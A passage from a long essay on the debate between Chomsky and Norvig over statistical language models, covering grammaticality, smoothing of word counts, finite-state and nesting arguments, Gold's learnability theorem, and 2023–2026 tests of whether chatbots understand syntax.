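Norvig's reply about insight has held up better. He suggested studying how well a model learns "as a function of data", and Yang and colleagues did this by comparing networks with children who had heard more speech. Conscious Entities allowed that someone might one day examine a network's internal numbers and learn something about meaning. Goriely and Buttery have since examined such numbers and found word boundaries, a more modest result.

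### Sentences that are neither right nor wrong

The essay's main scientific argument is about grammaticality. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, as in "The earth quaked," but Norvig found "It quaked her bowels" in real use. A grammar that sorts every sentence into grammatical or ungrammatical must either exclude this sentence as a mistake, with no principle for doing so, or let "quake" take an object and so admit many sentences that speakers would reject. A probabilistic grammar can instead represent "quake" as usually having no object and occasionally having one. The linguist Edward Sapir had remarked in 1921 that "All grammars leak." Speakers also disagree with one another about some sentences, and even with their own earlier judgments.

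The argument works only if probabilities are assigned to constructions rather than whole sentences, because rare words make even a grammatical sentence improbable. The proposal for "quake" avoids this problem because it concerns how often the verb takes an object.

Even so, hesitant judgments do not prove that grammar itself comes in degrees. Listeners also reject grammatical sentences that overload their memory, like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog. A follower of Chomsky can similarly say that the writer of the bowels sentence was stretching a yes-or-no grammar for effect. This reply is fair when the linguist has independent evidence about memory or style. Without such evidence, a linguist could use it to explain away any inconvenient sentence, which Norvig suspects linguists of doing.

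Norvig takes a second argument from the linguist Steve Abney. In it, a fifteenth-century Englishman orders ale at the pub every day during the Great Vowel Shift, when the pronunciation of English long vowels changed. If each vowel depended on a switch in the mind, and his flipped a day before the publican's, he would one day ask for ale and get eel. Norvig thinks continuous values in each speaker's mind explain more easily how the change could take two centuries. But the slow change would also be easier to explain if some people in a town used the old vowel and others the new, or if one person alternated between them. The example counts against the idea that everyone has exactly one setting, but it leaves open whether the settings themselves are gradual.

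### The listener's problem

Speech reaches the ear mixed with noise, and many stretches of sound fit more than one sentence. A listener has to work out which message the speaker most likely intended. Bayes' theorem, which Pullum applied to children, gives the answer:

P(message | sound) ∝ P(message) × P(sound | message)

"Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound so alike that a speech recogniser can barely separate them by sound. It can separate them by how probable each phrase is, because people say one far more often than the other. A language model supplies that probability. Norvig writes that nearly everyone who studies interpretation soon sees that it is a matter of probability. He suggests that Chomsky would have changed his mind if he had started from listening rather than speaking.

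But generative grammar describes competence, which speakers and listeners share, and was never a theory of speaking. A listener may well have to guess which sentence someone said, but that does not mean the rules for what counts as a sentence contain probabilities. Conscious Entities makes a similar point with a jigsaw puzzle. Someone doing one often has to choose between two pieces, but nobody would call the puzzle statistical.

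The computational linguist Martin Kay had offered a different account of why statistics helps. In a 2005 speech, quoted on Language Log, he said that resolving ambiguity depends on what would be reasonable to say in the circumstances, and is not a linguistic matter. In his account, statistics about neighbouring words stand in for that knowledge of the world, an approach he called an "ignorance model". On this view, "wreck a nice beach" is the less likely reading because of what people do and talk about, not because of grammar. If Kay was right, a linguist can accept all the evidence from speech recognition without changing any rule of syntax. He also expected very little from the statistical substitute, and the performance of chatbots has since shown that he was wrong about that.

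### A survey of science

Norvig tested Chomsky's claim that the statistical notion of success is new to science by opening the latest issue of *Science* and picking an abstract at random. It described an electrode for light-emitting devices and reported an efficiency of 54 per cent. He then went through the titles in that issue and in an issue of *Cell*, and the three Nobel prizes in science for 2010. He judged that every one was more about "accurately modeling the world" than about "providing insight", though all offered some insight.

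Two issues of two journals, mostly about biology, are a poor sample of the history of science. Norvig also did all the sorting himself, and he warned readers about his own bias. The categories are a bigger problem. His list includes "Impact of Polar Ozone Depletion on Subtropical Precipitation", which names a cause and an effect. The prize for medicine went to in vitro fertilisation, a technique that is neither a model of the world nor an insight into it.

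In his survey, Norvig replaced Chomsky's phrase "approximating unanalyzed data" with accurate modelling, which is much broader. An experiment on an electrode, for example, varies one thing and measures another, so it does not produce unanalysed data. The survey does show that scientists spend much of their time on particular facts. The galaxy survey that Liberman cited is a better answer to Chomsky, because its astronomers recorded nature as they found it.

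### Plato and the television host

Norvig ends by asking why Chomsky would exclude observed speech from the subject matter of linguistics. He cannot imagine Laplace excluding observations of the planets from the study of orbits. He explains this by calling Chomsky a Platonist who cares about ideal forms and "perhaps a bit of a Mystic". As evidence, he quotes a passage in which Chomsky mentions Plato's theory that people remember knowledge from an earlier existence, then replaces the immortal soul with "human biological endowment".

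Leonardo Boiko, a reader who agreed with most of the essay, objected on Language Log to "underhanded strategies" of this kind. He wrote that Chomsky cites reincarnation as a historical precursor and thinks universal grammar arises from the physical structure of the brain. Boiko also noticed that the essay had at first said "a Mystic" without qualification. Liberman replied by recalling a 1965 lecture in which Chomsky called Plato's theory the only adequate account of human learning so far. When the philosopher Hilary Putnam stood up to protest, Chomsky told him that psychologists had not come up with anything better since. Liberman thought Chomsky liked to shock people and did not believe in reincarnation.

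Norvig's comparison of Chomsky with Bill O'Reilly drew more attention. O'Reilly, an American television host, had argued that God exists because nobody can explain why the tide goes in and out. Norvig grants that physics explains how tides work but not why there is a moon at a convenient distance. He then writes that Chomsky, who also cares about the deeper question of why things are as they are, is "in complete agreement with O'Reilly". One of Liberman's readers admired the cheek of this. The computer scientist Kevin Gold, an admirer of Norvig, asked in Reactor's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the Fight for the Future of AI* (2011) whether dismissing statistical models was as bad as dismissing physics. He pointed out that a modern algorithm could predict the motion of the planets without discovering Kepler's laws, and he thought science was about more than such predictions.

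Norvig's comparison of Chomsky to O'Reilly is unfair, and the tides example works against Norvig. O'Reilly wanted a purpose behind the tides, while Chomsky wants to know what in the human brain makes children settle on one rule and not another, which is a question about nature. Sailors could predict tides from tables of past ones long before Laplace derived them from gravity, and those tables are the closest counterpart to a statistical language model. Laplace's equations are the kind of theory Chomsky was asking for. In the 2019 version of his essay, Norvig wrote that they "readily" explain the tides, and by July 2026 he had changed this to "readily and concisely".

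## Whether word statistics can capture grammar

Between 1956 and 1969, Chomsky and others made four mathematical arguments against word statistics, each precise enough to check. They argued that a statistical model must give every new sentence a probability of zero, that a model that chains words together cannot handle agreement between distant words, and that a child has no time to learn the numbers such a model would need. The fourth argument came from a 1967 theorem by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, which many readers took as proof that children cannot learn a language from examples alone.

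### Sentences nobody has said before

Chomsky, in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky thought it fair to assume that no two neighbouring words in the first string had ever occurred together. English speakers nevertheless read it with the normal intonation of a sentence, but read the second like a list, with a falling tone on each word. The first string is grammatical but meaningless, while the second is ungrammatical. A model that takes its probabilities directly from counts of word sequences would give both strings a probability of zero, so Chomsky concluded that it could not distinguish them.

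This follows only if the model treats everything it has not seen as impossible. Suppose that "green" occurs ten times in a small text, and that only five words are candidates to follow it. The simplest kind of smoothing adds one to every count:

| Word after "green" | Count | Unsmoothed probability | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 5 | 5/10 | 6/15 |
| tea | 3 | 3/10 | 4/15 |
| paint | 2 | 2/10 | 3/15 |
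| ideas | 0 | 0 | 1/15 |
| sleep | 0 | 0 | 1/15 |

The pair "green ideas" now has a small probability, taken from pairs that did occur. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that a better method, by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, was in print by 1953, before Chomsky made his argument. Pereira compares the zero probabilities for unseen pairs to a curve bent through every data point, which fits the old points perfectly but predicts the next one badly.

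Adding one to each count does not solve the whole problem, because "green ideas" and "green sleep" come out equally likely. Pereira's own model does better by giving each word a probability of leading to each of a few hidden classes, which in turn make some next words likelier than others:

P(w₂ | w₁) = Σ_c P(w₂ | c) P(c | w₁)

Here w₁ and w₂ are neighbouring words and c is a class. To see how this works, take two classes and some invented numbers. "Green" leads to class A with probability 0.9 and to class B with probability 0.1. Class A produces "ideas" once in 1,000 times and "sleep" once in 100,000, and class B does the reverse. Then

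P(ideas | green) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000901

P(sleep | green) = 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

So "ideas" is about eight times as likely as "sleep" after "green", even if the text contains neither pair. Nobody has to define the classes in advance. The training procedure starts from arbitrary values, estimates which class probably linked each pair of words in the text, revises the values to match, and repeats. The classes also save storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a table of all pairs has 10 billion entries, while 16 classes need about 3.2 million numbers.

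Pereira trained a model with 16 classes on newspaper text. It rated "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. To rule out the possibility that Chomsky's sentence had itself appeared in the newspapers, Norvig repeated the test on books published between 1800 and 1954. He used no classes and a crude form of smoothing, and still found a factor of about 10,000. Norvig also reports that every one of the word pairs had occurred, contrary to Chomsky's assumption. The syntactician Jon Sprouse and his colleagues also concede that the argument fails for these two strings. Their 2018 paper, *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, reports a factor of about 38 using sequences of three words.

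The factors range from 38 to 200,000 depending on the model, so they do not measure how grammatical a sentence is. Chomsky made a broader point in 1956 that these tests do not address. He wrote that if someone ranked all strings of a given length by how closely they match the statistics of English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered through the list "from top to bottom". Norvig considers it an advantage that a statistical model rates "Effective green products sell well" far above both of Chomsky's strings. This helps in judging how sensible a sentence is, but the sentence about products is no more grammatical than "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". GPT-2's preference for "Snails died the old" is an example of what Chomsky described. Comparing a string with its reversal avoids this problem because both contain the same words.

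Chomsky went further in 1969, when he called the notion "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless one". Norvig takes Chomsky's reason to be that new sentences would have probability zero. But the philosopher W. V. Quine quotes more of the passage in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), and it contains a different argument. Chomsky was attacking Quine's account of language as a set of dispositions to respond to circumstances. He said that, on the evidence, the probability of his producing a given English sentence was indistinguishable from that of his producing a given Japanese one. Quine answered that Chomsky had left out the circumstances, and that solubility would be a useless notion too if it meant the probability that something dissolves whether or not it is in water.

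The same answer applies to language models. They assign probabilities based on the preceding words, so after a page of English they give a far higher probability to the next sentence being English than Japanese.

### Chains, states and trees

In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), the psychologist George Miller and Chomsky reprinted some text from a word chain, or n-gram model, in which each word depends on the four before it. Part of it reads "road in the country was insane especially in dreary rooms". Each stretch of a few words is good English, but the text as a whole has no plan.

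Smoothing cannot repair this, and it does not help with agreement between distant words either. Norvig's example is "I never, ever, ever fiddle" and "She never, ever, ever fiddles", where enough repetitions of "ever" will defeat any word chain. Yet a very small machine can get every such sentence right:

```
Start    → "I never"    → State 1
State 1  → "ever"       → State 1
State 1  → "fiddle"     → Start

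Start    → "she never"  → State 2
State 2  → "ever"       → State 2
State 2  → "fiddles"    → Start
```

The machine stays in State 1 or State 2 no matter how many times "ever" occurs, so the state preserves the one fact that matters. Computer scientists call any machine with a fixed number of states a finite-state device. A word chain is a special case in which the state is the last few words. Chomsky described a machine with this structure in 1956, using letters instead of words, and noted that it could do something no word chain could.

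An argument earlier in the same paper is stronger, because it defeats every finite-state device. "If" needs a "then", and "either" needs an "or", but a whole sentence can come between the two, and that sentence can contain another such pair. An example is "If either Ann sings or Bob dances, then we leave." The partners arrive in reverse order, so a device has to keep track of every opening word that is still waiting for one. With two kinds of opening word and m levels of nesting, there are 2ᵐ possibilities, and Chomsky showed that the device needs at least that many states. Ten levels require 1,024 states and fifty require more than 10¹⁵. If English sets no limit on the levels, no fixed number of states is enough. Rules that refer to phrases can do the job in two lines:

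```
Sentence → if Sentence then Sentence
Sentence → either Sentence or Sentence
```

The argument depends on sentences having no maximum length. Chomsky granted that if they had one, a list of all the sentences would count as a finite-state grammar, but he thought it would be too complex to be useful. Kornai, in *Natural Languages and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (1985), argued that human languages are finite-state after all and that computers of the time could handle the number of states. But word chains fail even on his view, because he also proved that human languages are not "locally testable", which roughly means that checking which short stretches of words a string contains is not enough to tell whether it is a sentence.

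*Finitary Models of Language Users* accepts that no device with bounded memory, "man presumably included", can produce all and only the grammatical sentences of a language. Miller and Chomsky wrote that the right test for a model of a speaker is whether it shares a human speaker's limitations. The argument from nesting therefore concerns competence and does not show that a finite-state machine would use language worse than a person does.

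Nor does it count against probabilities, which can go on rules instead of words. In Chomsky's toy grammar, suppose that a noun phrase is T + N nine times in ten and T + N + who + VP one time in ten, and that each choice between two nouns or two verbs is even. The probability of "the man hit the ball" is the product of the choices that produce it:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

A grammar whose rules have probabilities still gives sentences tree structures. Sentences with more embedded clauses become rarer, but their probability never reaches zero. In *Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Languages*, Suppes (1970) wrote that some linguists had confused this method with word chains. He tested seven noun-phrase rules on the speech of Adam, a boy of about 26 months. The rules came fairly close for single nouns, predicting 1,556 where Adam produced 1,445, but they predicted only 114 pairs of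 nouns, such as "Daddy racket", where he produced 231.

Suppes said the grammar had to be rejected by ordinary statistical standards. But the size of the error suggests that Adam's possessives need their own rule. A grammar without probabilities would not have revealed this, because it would have allowed both kinds of phrase.

### Counting the parameters

Miller and Chomsky also estimated how much a child would have to learn to speak using a word chain. Their example sentence begins "The people who called and wanted to rent your house", and its main verb, "are", is the seventeenth word. A chain needs at least the 15 preceding words to connect "are" with "people". With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, that gives 1,000¹⁵, or 10⁴⁵, different contexts. For a more generous estimate, they replaced words with grammatical categories and allowed only four possible categories at each step. That still left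 4¹⁵, or about 10⁹, values for the child to learn in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds.

Norvig's reply that training can set many values together addresses the weak step in Miller and Chomsky's argument. They assumed that a learner stores a separate value for every context and can estimate it only from occurrences of that context. This is true of a table of counts, and their arithmetic is a good reason not to believe that children build one. Pereira's model with hidden classes already does not fit this assumption, because every pair of words that passes through a class helps set the values for all the other pairs that do.

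Transformers also work without a separate entry for each context, on a much larger scale. Formally, a transformer with a fixed context is itself a word chain. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces and computes the probability of the next one from at most 1,024 earlier ones. That allows more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible contexts, far beyond anything Miller and Chomsky considered. A table would need a row for each context, but the largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters.

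A transformer needs far fewer parameters than a table because it uses the same ones at every position and in every context. In a table, "the keys are" and "the keys to the cabinet are" belong to different rows, so an example of one has no effect on the other. In a transformer, an example of either adjusts parameters that are also used to predict the other. GPT-2 still has a formal limit, since more than 1,024 repetitions of "ever" between the subject and verb would push the subject out of its context, but no speaker will need such a sentence. Sharing parameters allows a network to learn agreement in general but does not guarantee that training will lead to the right rule, so researchers test trained models on minimal pairs.

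The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a model is to learn. Statistical learning theory uses measures such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines can do this for three points on a page but not for four. Waves whose only parameter is frequency can do it for any number of suitably placed points, so a family with one parameter can be harder to learn than one with many. Pereira notes that some infinite families of models are learnable from a limited sample, while a finite family may take impossibly long to search.

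Part of the original complaint still holds. Miller and Chomsky stressed that a learner would need an enormous amount of text, and an LLM does train on far more words than any child hears. Finding out how much grammar a network can learn from as few words as a child hears requires experiments, not arithmetic about tables.

### Gold's theorem

Gold asked what a learner could learn from examples, whatever its method. Levelt (1975) traces this line of research to a challenge in a 1957 paper by Miller and Chomsky.

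Gold defined a language as a set of sentences. The learner knows a class of possible languages, and someone presents sentences from one of them, one at a time. The sentences can come in any order and can repeat, but every sentence of the language must eventually appear. Nobody tells the learner that a string is ungrammatical. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner identifies the language "in the limit" if, for every such presentation, it reaches a correct guess after finitely many sentences and never changes it. A class is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every language in the class.

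The theorem states that a class is not identifiable if it contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, isolates the property that makes the proof work. The class includes an endless series of languages, each containing the one before and more, together with a language that combines them all:

L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …  and  L∞ = L₁ ∪ L₂ ∪ L₃ ∪ …

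Suppose L₁ contains only the phrase "very good", L₂ adds "very very good", L₃ adds a phrase with a third "very", and so on, while L∞ allows any number. An adversary repeats "very good" until the learner guesses L₁, then adds "very very good" until the learner guesses L₂, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the adversary keeps presenting phrases from that language, and the learner fails to identify it. If the learner always makes the expected guess, it hears every phrase in L∞ in the long run but keeps changing its mind, so it fails to identify L∞. Every learner therefore fails on at least one of these languages.

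These languages are very simple. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class relate to one another. Johnson corrects several writers who thought that the theorem was about complicated grammar, or about clauses inside clauses. If a class contains only one language, however complex, a learner can identify it by always guessing that language. The class of all finite languages is also identifiable, by a learner that always guesses exactly the sentences it has heard so far.

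Some people used Gold's theorem to argue for innate grammar. They reasoned that children learn their language without being told which strings are ungrammatical, so something inborn must restrict the languages they consider. Chomsky's proposal that languages differ in the settings of a few switches would be restrictive enough, because twenty two-way switches allow only about a million languages, and a finite collection cannot contain Gold's infinite series. Pereira replies that such a strict limit is neither necessary for learning nor sufficient to make it practical.

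Norvig writes that "Chomsky and others" took Gold's result to show that children need an innate language organ. It is less clear that Chomsky himself did. Johnson discusses a 1986 passage in which Chomsky warned against applying closely related results, because they concern sets of sentences and not the state of a speaker's mind. Johnson thinks this objection is mistaken, but it would be odd for Chomsky to raise it if his case had rested on Gold's result.

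### Random sentences and real children

Gold's adversary can withhold a sentence for as long as it takes to mislead the learner. In a 1969 Stanford thesis, J. J. Horning considered languages whose grammars have probabilities attached. If sentences arrive at random with those probabilities, a sentence's absence becomes evidence, as in Pullum's explanation of why children avoid "She's taller than I'm". Suppose the grammar for L∞ produces "very good" half the time. The chance of hearing "very good" twenty times in a row is then about one in a million, so a learner who hears this can safely prefer L₁. In Gold's setting, the same twenty phrases could just as well be the start of a presentation of L∞.

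Johnson points out that a learner cannot escape Gold's theorem just by treating missing sentences as evidence, because the theorem covers learners of every kind. Horning avoided the theorem by changing the assumption about how the learner receives sentences.

Norvig summarises Horning's result as showing that a learner can identify probabilistic context-free languages to within an arbitrarily small error. These are the languages that Chomsky's rewriting rules produce when the rules have probabilities. Pereira connects the result with a preference for simple grammars, because the learner initially gives more weight to grammars with shorter descriptions and then adjusts the weights to fit the data. He also notes that the result doesn't establish how many sentences the learner needs. Finding the best probabilities for a grammar with hidden structure can also be computationally infeasible. And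 Horning's learner assumes from the start that the language has rewriting rules, which a follower of Chomsky could fairly call innate knowledge of phrases. These limits are compatible with Norvig's conclusion that Gold's theorem is not a convincing argument for a detailed innate grammar.

Johnson's criticism does not depend on probabilities. He contrasts languages that are identifiable in Gold's sense with languages that are "acquirable", meaning roughly that almost any normal child in almost any normal surroundings will learn them, or something close enough, by about the age of five. Gold's standard is stricter in requiring success on every possible presentation and on exactly the right language, but looser in setting no deadline. Johnson cites an estimate that a child needs about 4.3 million sentences. If the number of sentences were limited in advance, a learner could not reliably distinguish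 even two languages that share a sentence, because a presentation could repeat that sentence until the limit was reached.

The argument for innateness uses both meanings of "learnable". Its first premise is that without constraints, languages are not learnable from examples alone, but Gold proved this only for identifiability. Its second premise is that human languages are learnable, but observing children shows only that these languages are acquirable. Neither property implies the other, so the conclusion does not follow. Johnson compares the case with Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which does not cause problems for people who use calculators. Children may well have inborn constraints on the languages they can learn, but showing this requires other evidence.

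### What survived

Chomsky's proofs about Markov chains and finite-state devices still hold, and they applied to the statistical models that linguists knew in the 1950s. They do not apply to statistical learning in general, which can use hidden classes, trees or shared parameters. Chomsky at first left this possibility open. In a 1957 footnote that Norvig quotes, he did not argue that a useful statistical model was "unthinkable", only that every suggestion he knew of had obvious flaws.

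Pereira granted that formal linguists had a substantive reason for ignoring later statistical work, because even the successful models failed to capture the recursive nature of language, in which phrases contain further phrases. By 2000 he thought that models that assign probabilities to grammatical structures were beginning to capture it. He wrote that the quantitative results of learning theory were still too coarse to rule out many of the possible mechanisms by which children might learn language. Researchers therefore still had to train models on the amount of language a child might hear, then check which rules the models learned.

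## The 2023 claim that chatbots do not understand

By the end of 2022, anyone with an internet connection could get a statistical model to write grammatical English. On 8 March 2023, the New York Times published an essay by Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, a director of AI at a technology company. They granted that ChatGPT's language seemed human, but argued that there was no real thought behind it.

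### Describing, predicting and explaining

Chomsky and colleagues argue from three premises:

1. Machine learning describes and predicts. It "does not posit any causal mechanisms or physical laws".
2. Intelligence explains, which means saying what could not be the case as well as what is the case.
3. ChatGPT and similar programs can learn anything, true or false, so they cannot tell the possible from the impossible.

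They conclude that such programs lack "the mark of true intelligence". Because the fault lies in the design, they call the defects "ineradicable".

Their example is a falling apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. The claim about gravity is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if things had been different.

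The first premise describes correctly what developers train a language model to do. It does not settle what the model contains after training. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, imagines a physicist who is unsure whether gravity weakens in proportion to the distance r or to its square. The physicist writes one formula that covers both laws:

F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

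If α is 1, doubling the distance halves the force. If α is 0, it cuts the force to a quarter. Measurements that show a quarter push α to 0, so the physicist has chosen between two theories just by fitting a number to data. Piantadosi thinks that training a network is the same kind of search among a far larger set of theories. He also writes the formula in a second way, in which neither law is easy to see:

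F = (α(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

The expression on the bottom line is r² written another way, so the theory is the same. Piantadosi compares this to a trained network, whose billions of connections may contain a theory that nobody can yet read.

His example shows that fitting can produce an explanation, but not that it always does. The physicist put both laws into the formula by hand and would recognise either one. A network might fit the same measurements with something no physicist would call a law. Finding out whether fitting has produced an explanation in ChatGPT requires tests.

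The third premise is weak where it concerns facts. The essay criticizes machine learning systems because they can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI, replied within days in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, asking how a system fed false data could learn anything else. Children taught a false belief usually hold it too. A more serious version of the premise concerns human languages, and researchers have since tested it by training models on impossible languages.

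The essay also quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that scientists seek "powerful and highly improbable theories". A theory that makes more claims can be wrong in more ways, so it is less probable before anyone tests it. The essay suggests that programs that work with probabilities will miss such theories. But a language model assigns probabilities to the next word, not to the truth of theories. After "According to Einstein, apples fall because", a good model gives higher probability to words about curved space-time, however improbable the theory once seemed.

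### Watumull's essay and Chomsky's own claim

The press treated the essay as Chomsky's work. On the day it appeared, Bove (2023) credited him alone in the headline *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are ‘marvels of machine learning’*. Two months later, in *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Polychroniou, 2023), Chomsky said that he and Roberts had been consultants who agreed with the article, and that "the actual author" was Watumull.

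In the same interview he made a firmer claim of his own, that chatbots "cannot in principle match the linguistic competence of humans", because they work as well with impossible languages as with real ones. He said this comes from their design, so no future improvement in this kind of AI can overcome it.

Chomsky's claim was about competence, not performance. Asked whether programs could surpass human capabilities, he answered "definitely yes" as far as performance was concerned, and gave a laptop's calculator as an example. He expected that with more data and more parameters "the simulation of behavior will improve". He compared admirers of chatbots to someone who tells insect scientists that their work is obsolete because airline pilots navigate as well as ants. Studying the pilots would not explain how ants navigate.

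Four days later, Chomsky told Mirfakhraie (2023), in *ChatGPT and human intelligence*, that language models cannot, in principle, help explain how people acquire language. As in 2011, his criticism concerns what scientists can learn from the models, not how well they perform.

The essay becomes easier to test as it moves from the claim that ChatGPT is not an explanation of human language to the claim that ChatGPT cannot explain things, and then to the kind of mistake we should expect it to make.

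### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

The essay's example of such a mistake depends on two sentences that differ by one word. Round brackets mark what a listener has to supply:

```
John is too stubborn [ (John) to talk to Bill ]
John is too stubborn [ (anyone) to talk to (John) ]
```

In the first sentence, John is the one who won't talk. In the second, which leaves out "Bill", John is the person others would talk to. Shortening "John ate an apple" to "John ate" doesn't change John's role in this way, because he still ate something. The essay suggests that a program might extend the pattern of "John ate" and interpret the second sentence as meaning that John won't talk to someone or other.

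English has several such contrasts. Fong's lecture slides, *Generative AI and Language Understanding*, use "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please". The sentences look alike, but in the first someone else pleases John, and in the second John wants to please someone else.

A user on the website MetaFilter asked ChatGPT about the essay's sentence that morning, 37 minutes after someone had posted a link to the essay there. The essay itself does not report asking ChatGPT about the sentence. The MetaFilter discussion, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), gives the full reply. ChatGPT answered that John is unwilling to listen to others and that it is "difficult or impossible to communicate with John". This is the correct reading, in which John is the person others would talk to.

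Aaronson tried it too, and found that ChatGPT could tell from context whether the words were a complete sentence or a fragment. That is a slightly different question, and he included no transcript. Piantadosi also says, without a transcript, that models of the time got the sentence right.

ChatGPT did not make the predicted mistake in the little testing people did. The essay said only that such programs "may well" go wrong, and one correct answer can't show how often they do. Chomsky had also discussed the same sentence in print in the 1980s, so ChatGPT's training text may have included the explanation.

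The year before, *The Curious Case of Control* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022) tested language models on many sentences related to the essay's example, in pairs like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one to leave in the first sentence, and John in the second. Children learning English go through a long stage of wrongly picking Mary in the "promised" type. Most of the language models made the opposite error and picked John in the "told" type, which is odd because the "told" pattern is far more common in text. The essay's suspicion was therefore reasonable, since language models of 2022 did confuse who does what when a sentence leaves the subject unspoken, even though ChatGPT passed on the essay's chosen example.

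### Apples, ants and green ideas

Piantadosi says that models also handled counterfactuals correctly, but again does not show the exchange. The apple example is a poor test in any case, since many textbooks state that things fall because of gravity, and a system that had only memorised them would pass.

Early in 2023, Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for a short story explaining how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. In the story, a colony of ants builds a ship with miniature torpedoes and hits the carrier's weak spots. ChatGPT then added that the tale was fictional and that no ant could really do this, given the carrier's size and strength. A web search for the story's opening words found no match. ChatGPT had worked out a chain of events under an impossible assumption. It then said that the assumption was impossible, which, according to the essay, such programs cannot do. ChatGPT may have picked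 up the habit of adding such notes in training, but it gave a sensible reason for this particular case.

ChatGPT did less well in another of Piantadosi's trials. He asked why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is interesting, and ChatGPT gave the standard answer, that the sentence is grammatical but meaningless. He then asked for ten more sentences like it. ChatGPT's sentences included "Blue glittery unicorns jump excitedly" and "Black shiny kangaroos hop playfully".

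Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, object that ChatGPT's ten sentences are not nonsense of the same kind as Chomsky's original. A thing can be both blue and glittery, but it cannot be both green and colourless. They add that all ten sentences copy the word pattern of the original, and conclude that ChatGPT repeated an explanation without applying it.

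Piantadosi replied that keeping the grammatical pattern while changing every word is itself evidence of knowing some syntax, and that nobody had checked whether people would do better. He is right about the syntax. But the question was whether ChatGPT could use the explanation it had just given, and on this one attempt it mostly could not. (The first of its ten sentences, "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly", comes closer, since clouds don't dream.)

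### Sentence diagrams by machine

The essay claims that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) tested a similar claim by asking models to do the work of a linguist. The 2025 version compares GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

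They set four tasks of 30 items each. Since a model might have memorised textbook examples, they wrote new sentences and invented new languages. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided. These are the scores for the hardest part of each task:

| Task | o1 | Other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree for each meaning of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
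| Draw the tree of a sentence with phrases inside phrases of the same kind | 87% | about 36% |
| Mark the place a moved phrase came from | 93% | 20–27% |
| State where in a word a sound rule applies | 63% | under 14% |

One ambiguous sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out," which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. The researchers judged that only o1 drew an acceptable tree for each meaning, although it gave "out" an unusual label. GPT-3.5 treated "her cast" as a noun phrase in both trees.

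The third task included "When do you think she will arrive?", in which "when" asks about the time of arriving, not of thinking. o1 put one marker after "arrive" to show where "when" belongs, and another where linguists think it stops on its way to the front of the sentence. Llama 3.1 scrambled the words. Some of the 30 sentences in this task were of the "easy to please" type, which is closely related to the essay's "too stubborn" example.

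Another item was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented." The researchers asked o1 to embed another clause inside the others, and it produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented." Most readers will find this hard to parse, but it is grammatical. Nietzsche now admires the philosopher who wrote the prose. People rarely speak or write such sentences, so o1 had few to copy.

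Each invented language in the sound task had 40 words. In one language, consonants such as "f" and "s" always doubled between two vowels, and o1 stated the rule correctly.

The scores suggest that the essay was nearly right about the chatbots of its day. The version of GPT-4 in the study dates from the week after the essay appeared, and it got only one in five of the sentences with moved phrases right. The essay was wrong to call the defect ineradicable. The version of o1 that scored 93 per cent came out 18 months later, and it too was a neural network that had learned from text.

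Beguš and colleagues suspect that writing out intermediate steps accounts for the difference. They told the models which theory of syntax to use, so the study shows that the models can apply a linguist's theory, but not whether they could invent one. Beguš told Jason Pohl of UC Berkeley that advanced models don't just use language, "they can reflect on how language is organized". This may be true, but a correct tree may not describe how the model processes the sentence. Students also learn to draw such trees without observing how their own minds process sentences.

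Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) got worse results from a later OpenAI model, the smaller reasoning model o3-mini-high. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, they report that it failed to generalise basic rules for building phrases, though it did well on tests that depend on surface patterns. The failures count against any claim that reasoning models had mastered syntax by then, but the paper's title goes further than the evidence. OpenAI does not publish the model's parameters, so the researchers could examine only its answers, and wrong answers do not show that the model represents none of these principles.

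In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) measured this difference in smaller models with public parameters, using 48 sentences of the "told" and "promised" types in English, Chinese and German. They recorded each model's answers, then trained a simple classifier to find the correct subject from the model's internal numbers, much as Goriely and Buttery had looked for word boundaries.

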